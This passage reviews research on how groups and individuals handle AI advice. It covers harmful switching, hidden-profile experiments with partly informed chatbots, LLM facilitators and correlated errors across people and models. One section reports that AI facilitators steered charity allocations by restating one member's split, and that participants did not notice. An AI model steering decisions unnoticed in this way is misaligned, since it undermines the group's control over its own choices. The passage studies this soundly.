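Group-first teams did less harmful switching than AI-first teams, but they also missed more chances to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right. Both effects could occur because a team that has agreed on an answer may defend it just as firmly when it is wrong as when it is right. Once four people have discussed a puzzle and agreed, each has heard arguments for the answer and knows that three others accept it, so an AI that disagrees seems outnumbered. The pairs studied by Schultze and colleagues, who made a joint estimate before they received advice, also gave that advice less weight than individuals did.

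Natali and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Early agreement may have encouraged groupthink, and group-first teams had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while AI-first teams had two. Because both the order and the time differed, the experiment can't isolate the effect of order. A group-first team with an extra minute might have accepted more of the AI's corrections.

The comparison is also less clear because the researchers defined a team's first answer differently for the two kinds of team. For group-first teams, it was the answer they agreed on after talking. For AI-first teams, it was the confidence-weighted combination of their private answers. Suppose two members are privately sure of the right answer, while the other two have the wrong answer and are unsure. The weighted combination is right, so if an AI-first team then accepts the AI's wrong answer, the researchers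 count this as harmful switching. A group-first team with the same private answers might agree on the wrong answer before it sees the AI's. It would end up equally wrong, but the researchers would count no harmful switching.

Whether a group should talk before consulting the AI depends partly on which is more often right. The group-first teams were right on 58% of puzzles after talking, and the AI was right on 68%, so ignoring the AI would have lowered a team's accuracy on average. A panel of specialists with a weak AI system would have more reason to keep its own answer. The final scores don't show which order is better, because AI-first teams finished four percentage points ahead but their private answers had been eight points better at the start.

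### Discussion compared with a simple vote

Even when groups do better than individuals, discussion may not be the reason, because counting three people's separate votes might work just as well. Researchers tested this in an experiment at Stanford University that did not involve AI. They used social media posts about health, civics and science, half of them true and half false. Each participant judged ten posts, either alone or in a group of three that had to talk and agree on a verdict.

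The researchers also simulated trios that never spoke by drawing three people at random from the 124 who had worked alone and taking their majority verdict.

| Correct verdicts | Individuals | Groups that talked | Simulated majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| True posts | 70% | 71% | 77% |
| All posts | 76% | 80% | 84% |

The 40 groups that talked were significantly better than individuals at spotting false posts and about as good at recognising true ones, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. But they did no better than the simulated majorities, which scored slightly higher overall, though the difference could be chance.

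For this kind of claim, a chair could probably do as well by asking three people for separate written verdicts and counting the verdicts. The experiment may overstate how well voting works, because most of the students were right about most of the posts, and a majority vote works well when most voters are right. A persuasive error is a harder case because it may mislead most readers.

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, compared easy and hard claims directly. In their experiment, 250 students judged factual statements about politics, history and other topics. Groups of five voted on whether each statement was true or false, and the majority decided. Some groups could exchange typed messages for up to three minutes before voting, and others voted without discussion. This experiment didn't use AI either.

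Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of people had leaned towards the right answer beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40% had.

| | Individual votes correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, with chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy statements | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium statements | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
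| Hard statements | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

Chat doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements but lowered it on easy ones, even though individual votes on easy statements were slightly more accurate with chat. Burdea and Woon suggest that chat may have spread doubt and pushed groups towards guessing, though they note that this explanation doesn't fit all of their results.

Voting patterns offer another explanation. Without chat, at most a fifth of votes were unanimous, and on easy statements three or four correct members usually outvoted the one or two who were wrong. With chat, about two-thirds of votes were unanimous, so members tended to be right or wrong together. Group accuracy came close to that of individual members, so voting no longer helped on easy statements or hurt on hard ones.

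Two statements show how much a group's accuracy depends on what its members can prove. One claimed that the 1896 Olympic Games took place in Rome. Every group that chatted about it correctly rejected it, perhaps because one member who remembers that the Games were in Athens can remind the rest. Another stated that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun sales. Fact-checkers had rated this true, but every group that chatted about it decided it was false. A number that high can sound exaggerated, and a member who believed it would have had little proof to offer.

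A persuasive AI error can make an easy question hard by moving most members towards the wrong answer. The results on hard statements suggest that talking might then help, though groups that talked were still wrong more often than right. The students in the experiment brought their own misconceptions, which may have varied from person to person, but people who have read the same AI briefing may all believe the same false claim for the same reason. Discussion would then reveal fewer differences between them.

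### Why the puzzle teams and the COMPAS groups behaved differently

Natali and colleagues found that teams gave in to wrong AI advice less than individuals did, while Chiang and colleagues found that groups followed it more. The experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be right.

| | Natali and colleagues | Chiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Logic puzzles | Predicting whether defendants would reoffend |
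| Could a member prove the answer? | Often | No |
| Answer before seeing the AI's | Private, from every member | None |
| Discussion | Face to face | Anonymous text chat |
| AI advice | Answer with an explanation | Prediction only |
| Group size | Four | Two or three |
| Measure of reliance | Harmful switching | Over-reliance |
| Participants | Master's students | Online workers |
| Sample | 7 teams and 22 individuals | 92 groups and 93 individuals |

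Demonstrability may well explain the difference. A student who saw why the chatbot's answer to a puzzle was wrong could often show the others, but nothing in a defendant's record could prove what the person would do in the next two years. In the pilot study by Chiang and colleagues, people without AI advice were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. On 80% of the cases, at least a fifth of them disagreed with the majority. Groups that often disagree and have no way to settle it have a reason to let the AI decide.

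The private answers could matter just as much. In the puzzle experiment, members of both kinds of team answered privately before seeing the AI's answer, and "AI-first" meant only that they saw it before they talked. Each team therefore began its discussion with four opinions that the AI had not influenced. The COMPAS groups had no such opinions about the defendants they discussed, and Chiang and colleagues list this as one limit on how far their findings apply. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, teams with a correct first answer seldom gave it up, but teams with no answer or little confidence nearly always adopted the AI's. The teams with no answer or little confidence probably also knew less about the question, so this evidence can't isolate the value of answering first.

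Meeting face to face seems less likely to explain the results. People can hear hesitation in a colleague's voice and point to a puzzle on the table, which might help them correct an error. But being in the same room can increase pressure to conform, as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. Students in Burdea and Woon's experiment communicated only by typing and still corrected many mistakes on hard statements.

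The chatbot's explanations could have helped the puzzle teams, because four people have more chances than one to find a flaw in an argument. A bare COMPAS prediction has no argument to examine. Group size may also have contributed. Two people who disagree are tied, and some of the COMPAS groups used the prediction to break ties. A team of four can also split evenly, but it may split three to one instead.

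The two measures could give opposite results for the same decisions, as they did when Omar and Lena marked the same claims. A group that starts with fewer right answers than an individual but keeps them all can score higher on over-reliance and lower on harmful switching.

Chance could also explain the results, mainly in the puzzle experiment. The COMPAS result is less likely to reflect who happened to take part because it comes from many more groups, though it covers only one kind of task.

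No published study appears to separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving the same AI advice to individuals and groups on both puzzles and forecasts, and asking half of the participants to answer privately first. If groups resisted wrong advice better than individuals only on puzzles, demonstrability would be the more likely cause. If they did so on both tasks, but only after answering privately, the private answer would matter more. The two could also work together, since answering privately can leave a group with a member who disagrees with the AI, and demonstrability affects whether that member can convince the rest.

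## The view that the outcome depends on who knows what and on the AI's role

Some researchers think a group may catch an AI's error, miss it or make it worse, depending on which facts each member holds, which facts the AI has, and whether the AI gives advice or runs the discussion. The theory behind this view predates chatbots such as ChatGPT and explains why groups often fail to use what their members know.

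### Why groups miss what their members know

*Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) presents the information asymmetries model, in which discussion can improve a decision only when the members' separate facts mislead them and the combined facts would not, as in a hidden profile. If each member's own facts already point to the best option, the members could vote without talking and still choose well. Even with a hidden profile, groups without help usually find the best option no more than 30% of the time.

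Brodbeck and colleagues trace these failures to three habits. One is negotiating over preferences instead of pooling facts. Members say which option they favour, look for a majority and stop when they find one. A crowded agenda encourages this. In a study by Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie, groups made about 36 decisions in 56 minutes and did little more than combine their members' opinions.

Groups also tend to favour shared facts and facts that fit members' first preferences, as Stasser and Titus had already described. A long discussion can partly correct this, because members eventually run out of shared facts and start to mention unshared ones, but a group that agrees early stops before this happens.

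The last habit concerns how members judge the facts they hear. They find a fact more credible if someone else can confirm it, which Brodbeck and colleagues call social validation. They also accept facts that fit their preference at face value and look for flaws in the rest. A group can therefore hear every relevant fact and still choose the wrong option.

### A small hidden profile, with and without an AI

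Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena again have to choose between the reading scheme and the breakfast club, and there are nine equally strong arguments. All three members know the three arguments for the reading scheme: it is cheap, the schools have free rooms, and volunteers have signed up. The other six arguments favour the breakfast club, but each member knows only two of them. Ruth, for example, has heard from two head teachers that pupils arrive hungry, and Omar knows that a supermarket will donate the food.

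Each member knows three arguments for the reading scheme and two for the breakfast club, so all three members arrive preferring the reading scheme. If they pooled all their arguments, they would have six for the breakfast club and three for the reading scheme.

An AI system now receives the application forms, which contain only the three shared arguments. It writes a clear, well-organised page recommending the reading scheme. Every sentence is true, but the recommendation is a persuasive error because the AI received none of the arguments for the breakfast club.

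The page could do harm by raising the number of new arguments members need to hear before they back the breakfast club. Assume that members back the option for which they have heard more arguments. Without the AI, a member needs to hear two new arguments for the breakfast club, which bring the count to four against three. If members count the AI's recommendation as one more argument for the reading scheme, each needs to hear three new arguments to reach five against four.

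| | Private arguments needed to convince two members | Private arguments needed to convince all three |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | At least 2 of 6 | At least 3 of 6 |
| AI's recommendation counted as an argument | At least 4 of 6 | At least 5 of 6 |

Counting the recommendation is a mistake, because it rests on the same three arguments the members have already counted. But it looks like a fourth opinion from someone who has studied the question. It also makes the panel seem unanimous from the start, which gives members a reason to stop discussing before anyone mentions the hungry pupils.

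An AI with all nine arguments would pool them for the group. It could list the arguments and recommend the breakfast club, and each member would recognise some of them as true.

### Teams with a fully or partly informed chatbot

Zercher and colleagues compared these two kinds of AI in their experiment with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good qualities and three bad ones. The other three each had four good and six bad. The researchers distributed these 40 facts so that most students would prefer one of the weaker candidates at first. Students had ten minutes to memorise their own facts, stated a preference, and then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes.

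Some teams could also question Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, on a laptop. One version had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. The other recommended a weaker candidate. It had the 24 facts that a third team member would have held, including eight that no human on the team had. The researchers told students that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| | No AI | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
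|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| People in each team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 19 of 24 teams | 9 of 22 teams |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |

The fully informed chatbot more than doubled the teams' success rate. The partly informed one did not change that rate, which stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, although teams that used it mentioned more private facts than teams without AI.

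To benefit from the partly informed chatbot, a team had to reject its recommendation but use its facts, which were true and available from nobody else. Trust in the chatbot made it harder to reject the recommendation. Nine of the 22 teams in this comparison chose the candidate it recommended, though some might have done so without it, because the students' own facts favoured the same weaker candidates.

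Mistrust hindered the second step. In the recordings and chat logs, students questioned the partly informed chatbot more than twice as often as other students questioned the fully informed one, and got it to repeat its information more often. They also seemed more surprised by facts that only the chatbot had than by facts that only a teammate had. They discussed the chatbot's private facts at length, but nobody could confirm them. Zercher and colleagues think this made students doubt the chatbot as a whole and return to what they had believed before the discussion.

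The teams' first preferences support this account. All eight teams that chose Gamma with the partly informed chatbot included someone who had preferred Gamma from the start. The published statistics imply that 11 of the 28 teams using that chatbot had such a member. The pattern was much the same without AI, where six of the 11 teams with an initial supporter of Gamma chose it, as did one of the other 14. With the fully informed chatbot, success did not depend significantly on having such a member.

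Thirteen of the 22 teams rejected the wrong recommendation, and all thirteen would count as successes in a study of over-reliance. But rejecting a wrong recommendation guarantees the right answer only when there are two options, and these teams had four candidates, so they could still choose another wrong one.

The teams also gained little overall from judging the chatbot for themselves. A team that always followed it would have been right every time with one version and never with the other, or 50% of the time on average. The real teams chose Gamma in 27 of 56 cases, or 48%. They followed the fully informed version more often, so they had some sense of when to trust it. But some teams rejected good advice, and others rejected bad advice but then chose another of the weaker candidates.

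The experiment can be interpreted more favorably to the partly informed chatbot. It took the place of a third person, so two students with the chatbot did as well as three students without it. Nobody tested adding a partly informed chatbot to a full team of three, which would have one more person to confirm or challenge its facts. The difference in trust was also small, and disagreements with the chatbot may have caused part of it, since students reported their trust after the discussion. Because no student used the chatbot alone, the experiment can't show whether teams handled its wrong advice better or worse than individuals would have.

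### When the AI runs the discussion

A facilitator with no facts about the options can't recommend a wrong one because of incomplete information, but it might still help members share what they know. Alsobay and colleagues tested this with 281 groups of five, who had to choose a host city from the three described earlier. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator.

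Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. GPT-4o probably achieved this by calling on people by name, which it did in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

The extra facts did not lead to better choices. Groups chose the best city 23% of the time with GPT-4o, 30% with a human facilitator, 21% with the single message and 31% with no help, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If the groups had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city, instead of 23%. Their choices were more closely related to what they said about Myloria, the city that everyone's own facts favoured, than to what they said about the best city. We would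 expect this if members judged new facts by their first preference, but the experiment can't confirm that as the cause.

Members showed no sign of noticing the problem, rating their success about equally highly in all four conditions. They thought GPT-4o was better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators.

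A newer experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), found a large improvement. In it, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The facilitator, GPT-5, wasn't given the candidates' ratings. After new messages, it decided whether to step in with a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or an argument for an alternative. It wrote to the whole group in one version and to each member privately in another. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with either version, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator.

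The members' first preferences may explain why this facilitator helped and GPT-4o did not. Every member's facts pointed to the same wrong option in the city task but to different candidates in the hiring task, which gave members something to discuss from the start. Córdova and colleagues suggest making the task harder in future tests by giving everyone the same wrong preference. However, their experiment also used a newer model, smaller groups and better-timed messages, any of which could explain the difference.

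Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers measured success. They counted a group as a failure if only two of its three members chose the right candidate. Groups with the facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous, so the facilitator may have turned some two-to-one votes for the right candidate into unanimous ones. That would help a hiring panel that needs everyone's agreement, but not one that decides by majority.

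### Steering that members may not notice

Many committees make decisions that have no correct answer, such as how to divide a budget. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies of such decisions, with 879 participants. Groups of three talked for five minutes about how to divide money among three charities, and then each member proposed a split. They did this three times with different charities. The researchers used the splits to distribute $7,200, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

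The first study compared facilitators based on three models. The second compared having no facilitator with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other mostly asked questions, for example when members agreed without giving reasons. Neither version significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for it to rise because the typical group already reached the maximum agreement score.

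The facilitators did change where some of the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues found a likely reason in the transcripts. The facilitators often restated a split that one member had suggested, even an unusual one, and this could anchor the rest of the group. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a different split isn't necessarily a worse one. But a facilitator that is supposed to be neutral should not affect how much a charity receives.

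Participants seem to have noticed the facilitator's manner more than its influence. They preferred having one, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet members' messages were no more evenly spread than before, and people wrote slightly fewer of them (14 per discussion instead of 15). Participants complained mainly about interruptions and long messages. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators shifted the money.

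A facilitator could also spread one member's error by restating it, as in the earlier example of Lena's half-remembered study. None of the three facilitation papers tested this, because the researchers didn't plant false claims in the discussions.

### What "it depends" predicts

One objection to this view is that it can explain any result. Whether a group does better or worse with AI, the result can be attributed to which facts its members held. The pilot-selection experiment partly supports this objection. Zercher and colleagues had suggested that a partly informed AI would strengthen wrong first preferences by agreeing with them. After the experiment, they concluded that this mattered less than the students' mistrust of facts they couldn't confirm. They added trust to their account of teams with AI after exploring the data, so its role needs a new test.

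This view leads to several testable predictions about cases where an AI has only some of the facts and recommends the wrong option.

If all the members already prefer that option, discussion should rarely correct the error, even when their combined facts would expose it. This conflicts with the idea that discussion generally corrects mistakes. The results with the partly informed chatbot are consistent with the prediction, since no team chose Gamma unless a member had preferred it at the start. The theory also suggests that agreement from the AI should shorten the exchange of facts. The results fit this prediction less well, because teams with the partly informed chatbot mentioned and repeated more facts per person than teams without AI.

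Discussion should add little when group members know nothing beyond what the AI knows and reasoning cannot settle the question, because they have no private facts to pool. The groups that predicted reoffending were in this position, and they were not significantly more accurate than individuals. Members of the puzzle teams also all had the same information, but they could work out new reasons from it, so puzzles are a poor test of this prediction.

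This view's most distinctive prediction is that teams will be more likely to use the chatbot's information if a member can confirm it. Researchers could test this by repeating the pilot experiment with the partly informed chatbot and giving one student a copy of the chatbot's eight private facts. The team as a whole would have no more information than before, but if social validation matters as much as this view holds, more teams should use those facts and choose Gamma. The student might also change preference after reading the extra facts, so the researchers would need a comparison group in which one student gets the same facts and the chatbot doesn't have them.

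The view predicts that an AI facilitator helps more when members start with different preferences than when they all favour the same wrong option. The city and hiring experiments fit this pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it. Researchers could test it by keeping the facilitator and task the same and changing only how they distribute the facts among members. If the facilitator helped equally in both cases, members' initial preferences would not explain why GPT-5 succeeded where GPT-4o failed.

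## Whether members' errors stay independent

Most calculations so far have assumed that group members make mistakes independently. But people who have read the same convincing briefing tend to miss the same error, so each extra member adds much less protection against it. How much less depends on how strongly their errors are correlated and how many members it takes to change the decision.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

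The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance, p, of choosing correctly. Suppose also that members err independently, so if Ruth is wrong about a case, Omar is no more likely to be wrong about it. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member, and its chance approaches zero as the group grows.

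Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, puts a number on this. For an odd number of members, n, and p above one half:

chance that the majority is right ≥ 1 − e^(−2n(p − ½)²)

With p at 0.6 and 101 members, the bound is 87%, and the exact figure is about 98%. With p at 0.4, the majority is right at most 13% of the time, by the same reasoning.

Keeping people apart doesn't make their errors independent. Three reviewers who never speak can still make the same mistake if the same page misleads all of them.

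Suppose three reviewers each catch an AI error with probability 0.6. If they err independently, a majority catches it 65% of the time, and at least one reviewer catches it 94% of the time. Now suppose the AI's briefing is very convincing in 40% of cases, and each reviewer catches the error in those cases with probability only 0.2. In the other 60% of cases the probability is 13/15, so each reviewer's average is still 0.6. The chance that a majority catches the error falls to 61%, and the chance that at least one reviewer does falls to 79%.

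Even with 101 reviewers, this majority catches 60% of the errors, the same as a single reviewer, whereas an independent majority would catch about 98%. By the theorem, a larger group is more likely to be right on the ordinary briefings but more likely to be wrong on the convincing ones, where each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. Aksu proves that a shared cause of error limits the majority's accuracy in this way whenever it can push members' accuracy below one half.

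### How many members it takes to reject the error

The damage from shared errors depends on the group's decision rule. The table uses the same three reviewers.

| Objections needed to reject the claim | Errors independent | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 79% |
| Two | 65% | 61% |
| Three | 22% | 39% |

Each reviewer catches 60% of the errors in both columns, so the total number of catches is the same. Sharing makes it more likely that all three reviewers catch an error and also that all three miss it. A group that acts on a single objection therefore loses the most, while a group that needs unanimity to overrule the AI gains.

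Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this result in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026). In their simplest example, two people are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. If their errors always coincide, both figures are 20%. Coinciding errors therefore do harm when only one person needs to be right, and help when everyone does.

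Even when reviewers share errors, acting on one objection catches more wrong claims than a majority vote does, but it also lets one mistaken reviewer block good advice. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of correct claims, independently of one another, 27% of correct claims will draw at least one objection, while only 3% will draw objections from a majority. A group can avoid most of these false alarms by following the "truth wins" rule and acting on a single objection only when the member can prove it, for example by showing that the journal never published the trial.

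### Effective group size

A formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling expresses the loss as a smaller group:

effective group size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two members' judgements, scored as right or wrong. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Correlation makes the share of correct votes vary more from case to case, as it would in a smaller group. The formula's effective size is the number of independent members who would produce the same variation.

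In the example, ρ is the variance in the reviewers' chance of success between the two kinds of briefing, divided by 0.6 × 0.4:

ρ = (0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.267²) / 0.24 ≈ 0.44

Three reviewers are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.6, independent ones. As more such reviewers are added, this number approaches 1/ρ, so a group of any size is equivalent to at most 2.25 independent reviewers.

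Effective size describes how much separate information the votes contain, but a group's performance still has to be calculated for each decision rule. A very large group of these reviewers has an effective size of 2.25, yet its majority vote does no better than one reviewer, while the chance that at least one member notices the error is close to 100%.

### People who share an AI system

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who receive the same AI advice err together more than people without it, and found that it depended on when they received the AI's help. In their first experiment, at a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 medical trainees judged whether the nodules on 30 lung scans were benign or malignant. Some had help from an AI system during a training workshop, some during the diagnoses, some at both stages and some at neither. The system marked the nodule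 and estimated the probability of cancer, and it classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

The trainees worked alone. The researchers then formed every possible committee of three within each condition, took its majority verdict, and compared its accuracy with what the same three people would have achieved if their errors had been independent.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee, if errors were independent | Committee, actual | Shortfall in points |
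|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 5.1 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 6.4 |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.0 |

Trainees without AI shared many errors, presumably because some scans mislead most beginners. When one of them misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 in the same condition also misread it. When trainees had AI during the diagnoses, this number fell to 26, partly because they made fewer mistakes overall. He and colleagues suggest that each trainee compared the system's output with their own reading, so different trainees learned different things from it.

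Giving trainees AI help only during training made them individually more accurate but slightly increased the shortfall. They had all seen the same ten annotated cases, which may have taught them to look for the same features. The increase is only 1.3 points, and the significance tests compare repeated simulations with the same trainees and scans, so they can't show whether it would recur with new trainees or scans. A second experiment with 240 other trainees and a simpler form of AI training found a smaller difference in the same direction (5.8 points against 5.2).

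These results are reassuring about AI advice that people can judge against their own evidence, but less informative about persuasive errors. On the five scans that the system got wrong, trainees who could see its answer rejected it about two-thirds of the time, so most committees would have rejected it too. However, the system gave no arguments for its answers, and the trainees could still see the scan. Readers of a briefing about an invented trial have no comparable evidence to check it against.

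*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reported results separately for cases where the AI was wrong. Seventeen people watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. An AI system coloured a marker red for a target and blue for anything else. One version marked objects instantly and was right 78% of the time, while another took around a second or more and was right 90% of the time. The researchers combined the individual answers into simulated teams, weighting each answer based on response time.

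| When the AI was wrong | Individuals correct | Simulated teams of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 50.2% | 74.1% |
| Slow AI | 61.1% | 100% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice made people comply without thinking and err together, while the delay gave them time to form their own view. The figures only weakly support this. A team of eight independent people with equal votes and the same average accuracy would be right about 50% of the time with the fast AI and 73% with the slow one. Both kinds of simulated team did better than that, so the weighting, or differences between the objects, must have had a large effect. The slow AI was also wrong on only about 15 of its 150 trials. It was more accurate as well as slower, so people may have treated it differently for either reason.

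### Shared errors without shared AI

Teams made correlated errors long before chatbots. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament in which some participants worked in teams and saw one another's forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster skill, they found that two people on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people on different teams. For three people, the figure was 1.21. Forecasters who had the same training but were not on the same team shared no extra errors. The comparison covers 1,894 people in 281 teams, but the organisers may not have assigned them at random, so like-minded people could have ended up together.

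The team effect was small compared with the effect of the questions themselves. Any three forecasters in the tournament were all wrong 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been. Much of this is expected, because some events surprise nearly everyone.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that AI had begun to add to these shared errors. Three 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecast is too low when an unlikely event happens. But the models also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

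Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. They had, but no more than could be explained by the crowd and the models both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out an influence. It also compared forecasts from around February 2023 with the answers of models that nobody could have used then. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models, which gave its members little reason to copy them.

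Another of Spiro's results suggests that influence may run in the other direction, with models learning biases from what people had written. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated some topics more than others, and its pattern across five topics closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Five topics are too few to establish that the models learned these biases from people, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. If they did, though, a person who has never used AI may still share some of its mistakes.

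### Consulting several models

Ruth, Omar and Lena could each ask a different model, hoping that one model's mistake would reach only one of them. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

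Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's measure of effective size. The comparison favours them, however, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of those annotators made was counted as correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Beaumaster and Schrater found something similar among copies of a single model. They gave models transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and asked which of two conventions each player was using for hints. The table covers players about whom the transcript contained some evidence. The last column gives the number of independent readers who would all be wrong together as often as the copies were, which differs slightly from Kish's measure.

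| Three readers | Wrong on average | All three wrong | All wrong, if independent | Worth in independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.6 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.1 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.5 |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but when one copy misread a player, all three of the other copies sampled also misread that player 78% of the time. Asking a good model the same question again is therefore a poor way to catch its remaining mistakes. Mixing models helped a little. Three different Claude models were all wrong at once less often than three copies of Opus 5.5, although they were less accurate individually.

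The decision rule matters for models as it does for people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Majority voting would discard many correct answers that a lawyer could recover by looking up each disputed point.

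Using several models should help more against invented details than against attractive misconceptions. Models guessing among thousands of possible answers seldom make the same guess. For example, chatbots gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. But an attractive misconception leads many models to the same answer. Omar would probably learn more by asking a second model an open question about trials of reading schemes than by showing it the briefing, which already contains the invented trial.

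Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. Among 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent in about 61% of cases. When accuracy is below 80%, adding advisers eventually makes such a split more likely than a correct majority. This happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%.

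Some disagreement is therefore normal in a good panel, and if a panel almost never disagrees on hard questions, its members probably share errors. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine equally accurate models with independent errors. Readers can also feel social pressure to go along with several models that agree, which is a separate problem from how strong that agreement is as evidence.

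### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another approach keeps the AI's answer away from the people until they have given their own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, also working independently, settles it.

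Group-first meetings also collect human opinions before the AI's, but here nobody discusses the case or revises an answer. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability:

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the second person sides with a correct first person, and where the second person sides with a correct AI. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the total is 82.6%, which is higher than the accuracy of the AI alone or of a majority of three people (78.4%). This method uses an average of 1.38 people per case, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that stops once two people agree.

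Berger and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from six existing sets of human and AI decisions on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. In all six sets, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the procedure. An organisation might accept the lower accuracy because the law or the people affected require a human to approve each decision.

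Shared errors can explain why the tree was less accurate than the AI. For example, the average accuracies could stay the same while people are right 80% of the time when the AI is right and only 30% of the time when it is wrong.

| | Errors independent | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 78.6% |
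| First person and AI both wrong | 6.0% | 14.0% |

The tree still beats the three people, as it did in the real data, but it no longer beats the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, the tree was 4.45 points more accurate. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right, but about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong.

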